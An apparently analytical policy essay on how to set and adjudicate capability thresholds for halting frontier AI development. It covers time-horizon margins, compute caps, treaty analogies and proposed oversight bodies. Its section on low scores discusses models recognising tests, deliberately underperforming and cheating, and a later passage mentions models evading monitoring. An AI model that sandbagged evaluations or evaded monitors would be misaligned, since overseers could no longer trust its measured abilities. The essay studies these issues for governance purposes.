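When Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, Anthropic had already had a higher-scoring model for about two months. By the end of November, its best internal model was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. Another forum user, dprkay, reads a METR chart as showing Anthropic's index rising by 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). At that pace, 6.9 points is just under three months of progress. OpenAI's internal model is a little over two months ahead of the released GPT-6.2 Astra on pretraining loss, at the pace Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured. Neither lead includes models that were still in training.

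Released models can also give a false idea of how fast AI is improving. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, an argument that is untenable given the internal models.

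Outsiders can see internal models if a company lets them. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had received benchmark scores for unreleased models. He accepted that Anthropic's redactions in METR's published report, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help other companies go faster.

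### Growth during the delay

If time horizons double every T months and the parties need d months to test a model, agree and stop, ability at the moment of the halt will exceed the measured value by a factor of

2^(d/T)

With a delay of six months and a doubling time of four months, the threshold must be lower than the feared capability by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Parties who feared an AI that could complete a month of work (167 hours) would have to set the threshold at about 59 hours. The table gives the factor for other delays and doubling times.

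| Delay | Doubling every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 64 | 8.0 | 3.3 |

METR originally estimated the doubling time at seven months, so a margin worked out in early 2025 and never revised would now be too small. Similarly, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, so a margin based on the earlier trend would have covered little more than half of the growth that followed.

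Forecasters have also underestimated the pace more recently. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The pace could also slow. gw attributes the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss to two years of research producing gains all at once, after the company had failed to scale up pretraining during that time. If that is right, the recent pace is partly a burst of catch-up, and a margin based on it would be too wide. But nobody could have predicted the burst from the earlier trend, so a margin based on that trend would have been too narrow.

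Whether a halt is already overdue can depend on which trend is used to set the threshold. Suppose the parties wanted to stop before a loss of 0.70, the start of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, and needed six months to stop. At the recent pace of 0.156 a year, they would have to set the threshold at about 0.778, which GPT-6.2 Astra has passed. At the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, the threshold would be about 0.711, which even OpenAI's internal model had not reached in November.

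A limit on pretraining loss would need less margin for delay, since each developer could stop its own run when it reached the limit. The parties would still need a margin for capabilities that developers could later add to existing models.

### How measurement error widens the margin

METR's interval for Mythos Preview extends to 55 hours, 3.4 times its best estimate of 16. Parties who wanted to be safe even if the true value was at the top of the interval would have to multiply 2.8 by 3.4, for a total margin of about 9.7. To prevent a 167-hour AI, they would have to stop when the best estimate reached 17 hours.

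Better tests allow a smaller margin. When METR increased the number of long tasks in its suite from 14 to 31, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Allowing for six months of growth, the safe threshold for a 167-hour AI would rise from about 13 hours to 26. That is nearly one doubling, so the extra tasks would have allowed almost four more months of development. Developers who want to keep training therefore have a reason to pay for more and longer tests.

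### Abilities that appear after the test

Developers can improve a model after someone has measured it. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index, which is about nine months of progress at 29 points a year. The internal model of August 2026 and Fable 5.2 also have nearly equal losses, and Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher. They may be different base models, but the difference is what one would expect from three more months of post-training on a model of the same quality.

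A halt that covered reinforcement learning would prevent most of these gains but would not stop people from building better harnesses. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on its old harness than on its new one, and suspects that the old one drew out slightly more of their ability. That effect was small, but Nvidia's harness had a large effect on ARC-AGI-3. Benchmark scores don't convert into hours, so the parties would have to guess how much to allow for future harnesses.

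Testers' level of access also matters. The commentary *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, about the Anthropic model of that name, argues that the British government's AI safety institute seems to have had only very shallow access to the model. Its author would not be surprised if such testers missed dangerous abilities that users later drew out, since users have much more time and newer techniques. Google DeepMind, by comparison, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. A model that refuses a dangerous task scores zero on it even if it could do the task, and someone may later find a way around the refusal.

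Suppose the parties assume that later techniques could double a model's time horizon. The factors multiply as follows, again for a feared ability of 167 hours:

| What the margin covers | Total factor | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Six months of growth | 2.8 | 59 hours |
| Growth, and an interval like that of Mythos Preview | 9.7 | 17 hours |
| Growth, the interval and a later doubling | 19.4 | 9 hours |

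### What a low score means

A tester can usually trust a high score if the model didn't cheat or memorise the answers. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to draw it out, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately done worse.

Models are getting better at recognising tests, and Fable 5.2 was the most likely to do so of the four Claude models in Anthropic's audit. The audit measured behaviour, so this result doesn't show that the model hid any ability, but it means testers can't assume that a strong model acts the same way in a test as elsewhere.

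METR checked for deliberate underperformance when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be holding back. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. But reviewing a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning is readable, so this check could get weaker as models approach the threshold.

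A model's failure on a test for a dangerous ability is less reassuring the more often the test misses that ability. Suppose experts think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has the ability. Models without it always fail the test, and models with it fail 30 per cent of the time, because of poor elicitation or because they hold back. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.5), or 23 per cent. If models with the ability failed only 10 per cent of the time, the chance would fall to 9 per cent.

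The short training pass that Larsen and colleagues suggest for auditors could make a low score more trustworthy, even when nobody has hidden anything on purpose. But it also adds to the delay.

### The cost of stopping too early or too late

A wide margin means forgoing whatever benefits better models would have brought. Suppose the parties set the line at a time horizon of 17 hours, and METR's best estimate of the growth rate is right. AI would reach about 49 hours during the six-month delay before development stops. Development would then stop about seven months before anyone could have built the AI they feared.

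The right margin depends on how the parties weigh the harm of stopping too early against the harm of stopping too late. If both harms grow in proportion to the length of the error, and each month late is k times as bad as each month early, the parties should accept a 1 in (1 + k) chance of being late. The top of an ordinary 95 per cent interval leaves a 2.5 per cent chance, or 1 in 40, that the true value is higher, so it suits parties who think a month late is 39 times as bad as a month early. Someone who expects a late halt to end in a permanent loss of human control would want a wider margin, while someone who expects a few more cyberattacks would want a much narrower one.

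Naam gives a reason to worry about stopping too early. If agents do far worse at real research than METR's benchmark implies, a threshold set in benchmark hours already includes a large, unintended safety margin, at least for dangers other than cyberattacks.

The leading countries could also lose their lead if they halted early and their rivals did not. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, but argues that halting seven months early would not necessarily use up the whole lead. Chinese developers progress partly by copying methods that American companies have already proved, and ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers would have less and less to copy and would probably slow down as well.

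### A threshold that models have already passed

With a margin of 9.7, the threshold for an AI that can do tasks that take a person 167 hours is 17 hours. Recent models reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is already over that threshold. One objection is therefore that an agreement with this threshold would require a halt on the day the parties signed it. Governments would be declaring that products people use every day were already too capable, and companies would have strong reasons to refuse.

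People could keep using the products they already have, which answers part of this objection. Larsen and colleagues accept that development would have to slow or stop now. They think developers have inadequate control over their models and inadequate security, and that society is not ready for AI that improves itself, so they consider it correct for the margin to put the threshold below current models. But since post-training could still make today's base models much more capable, a halt on pretraining alone might come too late even if it began immediately.

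Parties who reject an immediate halt could try to shrink the margin, and the most effective step within their control is to shorten the delay. If they tested every model as soon as its training ended, and agreed beforehand to halt on the score alone, they might cut the delay from six months to one. Growth during the delay would then add a factor of only 1.2, and even with an interval as wide as that of Mythos Preview, the threshold would rise from 17 hours to about 41. The leading models already seem to be roughly at that level, so the parties would have very little time to prepare.

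Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, and it wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier lab. The wait gives testers time before a new model can speed up the development of the next one, but the company's other development work can continue. Safety, alignment and security research are exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. The same article makes a similar complaint about the company's six-week delay to pretraining, since nobody outside saw the original start date or will see the new one.

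## Who would decide that the line had been crossed?

Anthropic alone decides when its delay in pretraining its next model has lasted long enough. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, notes that the company will postpone pretraining again if it judges in January that its safety and security work isn't good enough. Letting one company decide may work for a voluntary measure, but parties to a halt would need to know whose judgement bound them all. Microsoft and OpenAI faced a similar problem for nearly seven years, because a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

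### The clause that Microsoft and OpenAI abandoned

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would not extend to AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' later announcements. OpenAI's stated policy was that its own board would determine when it had reached AGI, so Microsoft had no say in the decision.

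A later agreement, reached in 2023, contained a more concrete test. The Information reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This suited the investors, who would be repaid before they lost anything, but it measures capability poorly. A mediocre system with a billion paying users might pass, while one that could design a pathogen might fail because it earned no money. The test also still required judgement, because a system's ability to generate profits has to be forecast and can't be read from a company's accounts.

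In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. But under the same agreement, Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran to 2032 and included models developed after AGI, so the panel's decision would not end them.

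They dropped the question six months later, when OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026 that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal.

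| Terms | Who decided | Test | What AGI would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's own definition of AGI | Microsoft's rights to newer technology |
| 2023 (reported 2024) | OpenAI's board | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | A definition the companies did not publish | Revenue share, exclusivity and research rights |
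| April 2026 | Nobody | Fixed dates and a cap on payments | Nothing |

In September, a little over four months after the last change to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". By then, nothing in the contract depended on the remark. Under the October terms, a formal declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI would have gone to the panel, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have ended if the panel agreed. Microsoft would have had a strong reason to dispute the declaration by citing the lower of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

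Dates and a cap solved the companies' problem because their concern was how much Microsoft would be paid and for how long. That solution wouldn't work for a halt, because a dangerous model may arrive before or after any date the parties choose. OpenAI also stood to gain from declaring AGI under the contract but would lose from declaring it under a halt, so a panel that waited for the developer's declaration, as this one did, would probably never meet.

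### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI had also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical triggering condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

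OpenAI's condition for assisting a rival specifies a probability and a deadline, more than most proposals for a halt do, but not who would estimate the probability. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind recently put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 65 per cent. Someone could argue from this that OpenAI should already be assisting DeepMind. OpenAI could answer that Legg was forecasting AGI from any laboratory, that DeepMind isn't safety-conscious enough, or that no rival can build AGI first because OpenAI already has, and OpenAI itself would decide whether those answers were right.

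No rival can enforce the promise either. If one could, it would gain by exaggerating its progress, because convincing the judge that it was close to AGI would turn a competitor into a helper. A halt that bound every laboratory at once would remove that incentive and give them all a reason to understate their progress, so the judge would need to see more than the laboratories chose to report.

### How the superpowers argued about 150 kilotons

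The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about as clear a limit as negotiators can write. The United States and the Soviet Union still argued about compliance for more than a decade, because each had to estimate the explosive energy of the other's tests from far away.

American analysts estimated the yields of Soviet tests from the magnitude of the seismic waves, using a formula based largely on tests in Nevada. The rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American one of the same yield. If the difference was 0.35 of a magnitude unit, and magnitude rose by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, the Nevada formula would overstate a Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75),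 or about 2.9. A test at the 150-kiloton limit would then appear to be about 440 kilotons. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a likely violation, but many seismologists thought the administration had not corrected enough for the geology.

The negotiators had foreseen the difficulty. The treaty's protocol required the two governments to exchange geological data and the true yields of some past tests, so that each could calibrate its formula. But the exchange would happen only on ratification, which stalled in large part because of American doubts about verification. The governments got past this by measuring tests together. Soviet scientists brought their instruments to a test in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans favoured a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from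 one end, and the speed of the crushing indicated the yield without any assumption about distant rock. Negotiators finished a new protocol in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

The new protocol allowed each side to take such measurements whenever the other planned a test larger than 50 kilotons, a third of the limit. The two governments also had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers can't predict a yield exactly.

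AI testers have a similar problem with capability scores. The same model scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness, just as the same explosion could be estimated at 150 or 440 kilotons depending on the formula. The equivalent of the 1988 remedy would be for American and Chinese testers to run their own harnesses on each other's models. The superpowers took 14 years to reach that point, and their weapons changed fairly slowly during that time. AI developers now release several generations of models in a year, so joint testing would have to begin before either side had grounds to accuse the other of a violation.

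### Rules, standards and the chemical weapons treaty

Lawyers call a limit like 150 kilotons a *rule*. The people who write a rule decide its content beforehand, and whoever applies it only has to establish the facts. Under a *standard*, such as a ban on "unreasonable" risks, the person applying the law works out much of its content afterwards, case by case. Rules are harder to write well but easier to apply. They also produce odd results near the limit, since a test of 151 kilotons is forbidden and one of 149 is not. A standard fits unusual cases better, but nobody can be sure what it requires until someone with authority decides, so it matters far more who that person is.

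The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a general standard with specific rules. The standard prohibits any toxic chemical unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The rules apply to particular chemicals, listed in three schedules, that states must declare and inspectors may check. Chemicals with few peaceful uses face stricter controls. For example, a state may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous group.

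The two parts make up for each other's weaknesses. Chlorine is not on any of the schedules, because industry uses it in enormous amounts, but a government that drops it on a town violates the convention. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018 was not on the schedules either, but the general prohibition applied to it. Member states added agents of that family to the schedules in November 2019.

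MIRI's drafts have a similar structure, with a general ban on superintelligence and with computation limits serving the role of schedules. An overall-capability trigger could be built the same way. States would prohibit training systems that people could not control, and a technical body would keep a list of tests and the scores it treated as sufficient evidence that a system was prohibited. A developer could then not avoid the ban by training a system that excelled at something the list left out. But someone would still have to apply the general prohibition to a model that scored below every listed threshold, and that person would face the vagueness that the list was supposed to remove.

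Some texts don't even set a standard, because their drafters avoid binding language. The signatories of the White House accord wrote that "we believe each company should implement" certain controls. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by someone whose team negotiated binding agreements with companies for the US committee that screens foreign investment. It says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could show that a company had breached a commitment worded that way. The committee's own agreements have to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and legally enforceable.

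An accused state's powerful ally can also end an investigation, as happened with chemical weapons in Syria. A joint team of the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks. In 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in the Security Council. No single OPCW member has a veto, so the next year its members were able to vote 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible.

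### Four bodies that might judge an AI system

People who want to slow AI development have proposed several kinds of judge, with very different powers.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it may inspect | Can it stop a training run? | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's agency | The US government, which may license outside testers | Models before release and during internal training and use | Yes, by a set procedure | It has no authority in China |
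| Embedded evaluators | At present, the company that admits them | Roughly what an employee can see, and less in practice | No | They have no role |
| AI Futures' third party | Left open, ideally with government support | The company's use of computing power, or its base models and training code | Only if an agreement or law provides for it | It would need a treaty to work in both countries |
| MIRI's council and technical body | The two governments together | Chips, facilities, code, data and models | Yes | The outcome depends on the kind of decision |

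### An agency in Washington

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Government agencies or testers they license would examine models. The government could block commercial releases and internal training that present "an unacceptable risk to the public", according to a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Under the pacing principle, the government could also stop developers from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

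Measurements may show whether a model has reached a threshold, but whether its safeguards have improved enough to match is a matter of judgement. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that contested judgements are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. He supports the power anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

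A fair process also takes time. If a developer could keep training through a three-month appeal, and the length of tasks AI could handle doubled every four months, its AI could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long by the time the appeal failed. Legislators could avoid this by having the agency stop the run first and hear the company afterwards. Companies' lawyers would fight that clause, because a company that won its appeal would have lost three months for nothing.

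Amodei's model for such an agency is the Federal Aviation Administration, according to Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. The president nominates the FAA's head and the Senate confirms the choice. President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress in AI, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he has cited the danger of China catching up as an argument for milder ones. A regulator he chose might set high thresholds and seldom find that anyone had crossed them. A different president might use the same discretion to punish a company that had displeased the White House. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, includes safeguards against such misuse of the power to block a model. An official who wanted to misapply a numerical limit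 would have to falsify a number. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues consider risk-based regimes weaker against a malicious or incompetent government, because the assessment of risk is subjective.

To deal with disagreement with China, Amodei relies mainly on the United States staying ahead. He wants it to pursue coordination on safety, but also to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop remote access from China to data centres. According to InfoCom, he reasons that a secure lead would give American companies room to be careful. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary.

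### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are independent experts who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its employees. Amodei would require every frontier company to admit them so they can assess whether its safety practices are adequate and work as described. The law firm Holland & Knight's guide, *AI Pacing Agreements*, cites METR as the kind of organisation he has in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the idea.

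Mowshowitz considers this an excellent commitment that companies have not fully kept. They let evaluators in but don't give them the full access an employee would have, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also asks who would decide whether a company's risk reports were good enough, and fears that a determined company could easily game them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law, SB 53, and kept a separate policy of its own.

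Evaluators can't order a company to do anything, and a company that gives them access can presumably withdraw it. They would still be useful under a numerical trigger, because somebody has to test unreleased models and report the scores. They are less suited to deciding what the scores mean for a company, because they depend on that company for access.

A company's claim is sometimes more credible because the law punishes lying. Tech Trenches complains that no outsider can audit Anthropic's delay, but still believes that the company postponed something. Anthropic had already told investors in its stock-market filing of 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. A law could attach similar penalties to the scores that developers report. This would deter outright lies, but developers could still avoid looking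 for high scores.

### An auditor who counts

The AI Futures Project's analysis of limits on pretraining loss depends on a reasonable third party to judge compliance, but the project's members are wary of giving such a party much to judge. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises schemes in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its argument for a model's safety unconvincing. He expects the auditors to rely on unprincipled judgements, because nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe.

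The group would prefer the auditor to measure a quantity. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors, ideally with government support, verify the reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would then cap the share spent on making models more capable. In their example, a company that spent 64 per cent on such research would have to cut that share to 19 per cent.

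An auditor could check those percentages, but only after someone had sorted the work into categories. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work or as capability work, and a company near its cap would have a strong incentive to choose the label that kept it within the limit. The auditor would still have to use judgement, although a mistake about one project would matter much less than a mistaken verdict on a whole model.

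American companies could break the law by appointing a private adjudicator and agreeing to obey it. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pact among rival laboratories to slow down could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection, so the firm thinks the government would need to take part and Congress might have to legislate.

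### A council with two members

MIRI's agreement is the only one of these proposals that specifies what happens if Washington and Beijing disagree. MIRI's *Summary* describes an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, that decides unanimously. The council appoints the head of a technical body that tracks chips, monitors training runs and tests new models. Because both governments must agree, the effect of a disagreement depends on what they are deciding.

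A large training run needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, so if they disagree, the run doesn't start, which is the cautious outcome. But if the technical body tightens a limit in an emergency, a disagreement restores the looser limit after thirty days. The council also approves short-notice inspections and confirms violations, and if it disagrees on either, it appears that nothing happens. A state has five days to answer an inquiry about its conduct, and if it denies everything, it can vote on whether to accept its own denial.

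MIRI modelled its short-notice inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the members of a much larger council vote against it within 12 hours. The two-member council could copy this by letting either government order an inspection that the other couldn't refuse. Governments might use that right to look for trade secrets, or they might not use it at all, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

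If the council is deadlocked, the agreement allows a state with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence to impose sanctions, appeal to the United Nations Security Council or, as a last resort, carry out a narrow cyber or military strike. The United States and China, the founding members, could each veto Security Council action against themselves, so if one made a serious accusation against the other, the accuser would ultimately decide whether the line had been crossed. A state could also leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to cooperate while the others made sure that it did not keep the means to pursue superintelligence.

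Under the nuclear test treaty, too, each superpower relied on its own instruments and consulted the other when it had doubts. That arrangement survived because neither side thought a somewhat oversized test would decide the contest between them. Rival states might believe that AGI would decide theirs. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model in which two states choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then repeatedly decide whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. As AGI seems to get closer, less time remains to punish a cheat, so verification deters less. If the threshold were near AGI, the most difficult disputes would therefore arise when a ruling against a state would be hardest to enforce.

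RAND's researchers also find that a state can't prove its restraint to a rival unless it can see what its own AI industry is doing. An American agency with the powers Amodei proposes would therefore be useful to an international body even without authority abroad, provided that China built something comparable. RAND suggests that the more open side could help pay for the other's oversight, since mutual restraint is possible only if the state more burdened by transparency can accept it.

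MIRI wants the two governments to open secure channels, warn each other of major training runs and test their verification methods together before agreeing on binding limits. In September the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China, a move Amodei applauds. A hotline would let the governments tell each other about accidents, but it wouldn't give anyone a way to measure a model.

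## Do compute limits or combined measures work better than one capability score?

Drafters who want to stop the growth of general capability often regulate training compute, because governments that can't agree on how to measure a model may still agree on how much compute a developer may use to train one. Other proposals use several capability scores together, so that one measure can make up for another's weaknesses.

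### Why drafters count operations

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would forbid new training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is below the computation used for some well-known 2025 models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

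*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, where the sensible course is to brake before seeing the edge. A compute cap therefore applies from the day the agreement starts, without waiting for any model to reach a trigger. Because nobody knows where the danger begins, the paper prefers to risk setting the limit too low. Better training methods will also make a model trained at the limit more capable by the time any agreement takes effect.

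Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge abilities. Scher estimates that about three factories worldwide make the central component of AI chips, and that one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home. Large data centres are therefore hard to hide. Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If each chip manages 10^15 operations a second, about half its peak speed, a secret cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24.

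Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use. One method is to slow the connections between groups of chips, which would hinder large training runs because they constantly exchange data between groups, but would barely affect a model answering questions. Another is to have the owner record what the chips did and let inspectors repeat a small sample of the work elsewhere. Scher describes this research as early-stage.

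The number of operations used to train a model doesn't show whether it is general or narrow, so the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a second condition. They treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that took 10^24 operations to learn chess or weather forecasting would not qualify. The Commission reasons that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives it a wider range of abilities than other outputs do. Both conditions are only indicative, so a model that meets them but can do only a narrow set of tasks falls outside the category.

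The second condition would exempt harmless specialised systems from a halt. It would also exempt a dangerous system that designed proteins but produced no language, so such a rule would still need separate limits for specific hazards.

| Text | Training compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, lower limit | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| European Commission guidelines, with the output condition | 10^23 | Model counts as general-purpose |
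| Scher and colleagues, upper limit | 10^24 | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra duties for systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety duties for frontier models |

### Most Claude models used less

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations each, and in many cases far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, 机器之心 reports. The California and New York laws set their thresholds at 10^26, so a halt based on that figure would not have applied to most of that year's Claude models.

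Kaplan says algorithmic progress has been so rapid that total training compute is now a much weaker indicator of a model's ability than pretraining loss. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who likewise called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

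Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figure, and McCandlish gave no exact numbers. But Anthropic has been asking since June for the legal threshold to be lowered to 10^25, which would bring more of its own models under the law, so it had little to gain from understating how much compute it used.

The disclosure doesn't show that computation has stopped mattering. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A cap on a single training run doesn't cover the experiments that made the run efficient. Whether it covers other work depends on the counting rules. The EU AI Act counts computation used to generate synthetic training data. Scher and colleagues count all training operations, so a developer couldn't avoid their cap by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning,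 as it could with a limit on pretraining loss.

Efficiency weakens any fixed cap over time. Suppose a developer gets r times as much from the same computation each year. The number of years before a run of 10^24 operations matches what 10^26 achieves today is

ln(100) ÷ ln(r)

That takes 4.2 years if efficiency triples every year and two years if it rises tenfold every year. Officials could lower the cap to compensate, but after two years of tripling they would have to cut it from 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^23. Sixteen H100s could reach that in 80 days, so officials would also have to tighten the limit on unmonitored chips.

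For this reason, MIRI's agreement also restricts AI research, but Scher admits that checking compliance with such a ban looks hard and calls this one of the plan's weak points.

Some methods may improve training efficiency less in runs below the cap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. If many methods behave like this, a low cap would stay effective for longer than the calculation above suggests. Researchers limited by the cap would also have trouble discovering methods that help only in larger runs.

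### Kaplan's additional measures

Besides pretraining loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, according to 凤凰网. 机器之心 reports that he would also track how far humans remain involved in that research. OpenAI's proposal is broadly similar, since Altman and Brockman want perplexity used "alongside other evaluations".

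Kaplan's measure of overall ability would be an index such as the ECI, calculated after reinforcement learning so that it includes progress that the loss doesn't measure. The index would bring back the problem of choosing benchmarks and weights, but a developer would have something to lose by scoring badly on purpose.

A high score for evading monitoring means that people may not notice when a model does something wrong, which makes it a different kind of measure from an index of how much the model can do. Evaluators inside the company would be well placed to test for evasion in unreleased models, which 机器之心 describes as most likely to speed up further research.

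The acceleration of research matters because Kaplan wants to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and general ability is only an indirect sign of that. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that the share of research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. It used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate, and a rival would reasonably want someone else to make them if the estimate could trigger a halt.

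AI could do a large share of the work without speeding up development by as much, since it may take over tasks that weren't holding researchers back. METR found that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed, but also that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, according to McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat. Parties to a halt would have to decide whether they feared AI's share of the work, the speed of development or the loss of human contributions, because each could cross a limit at a different time.

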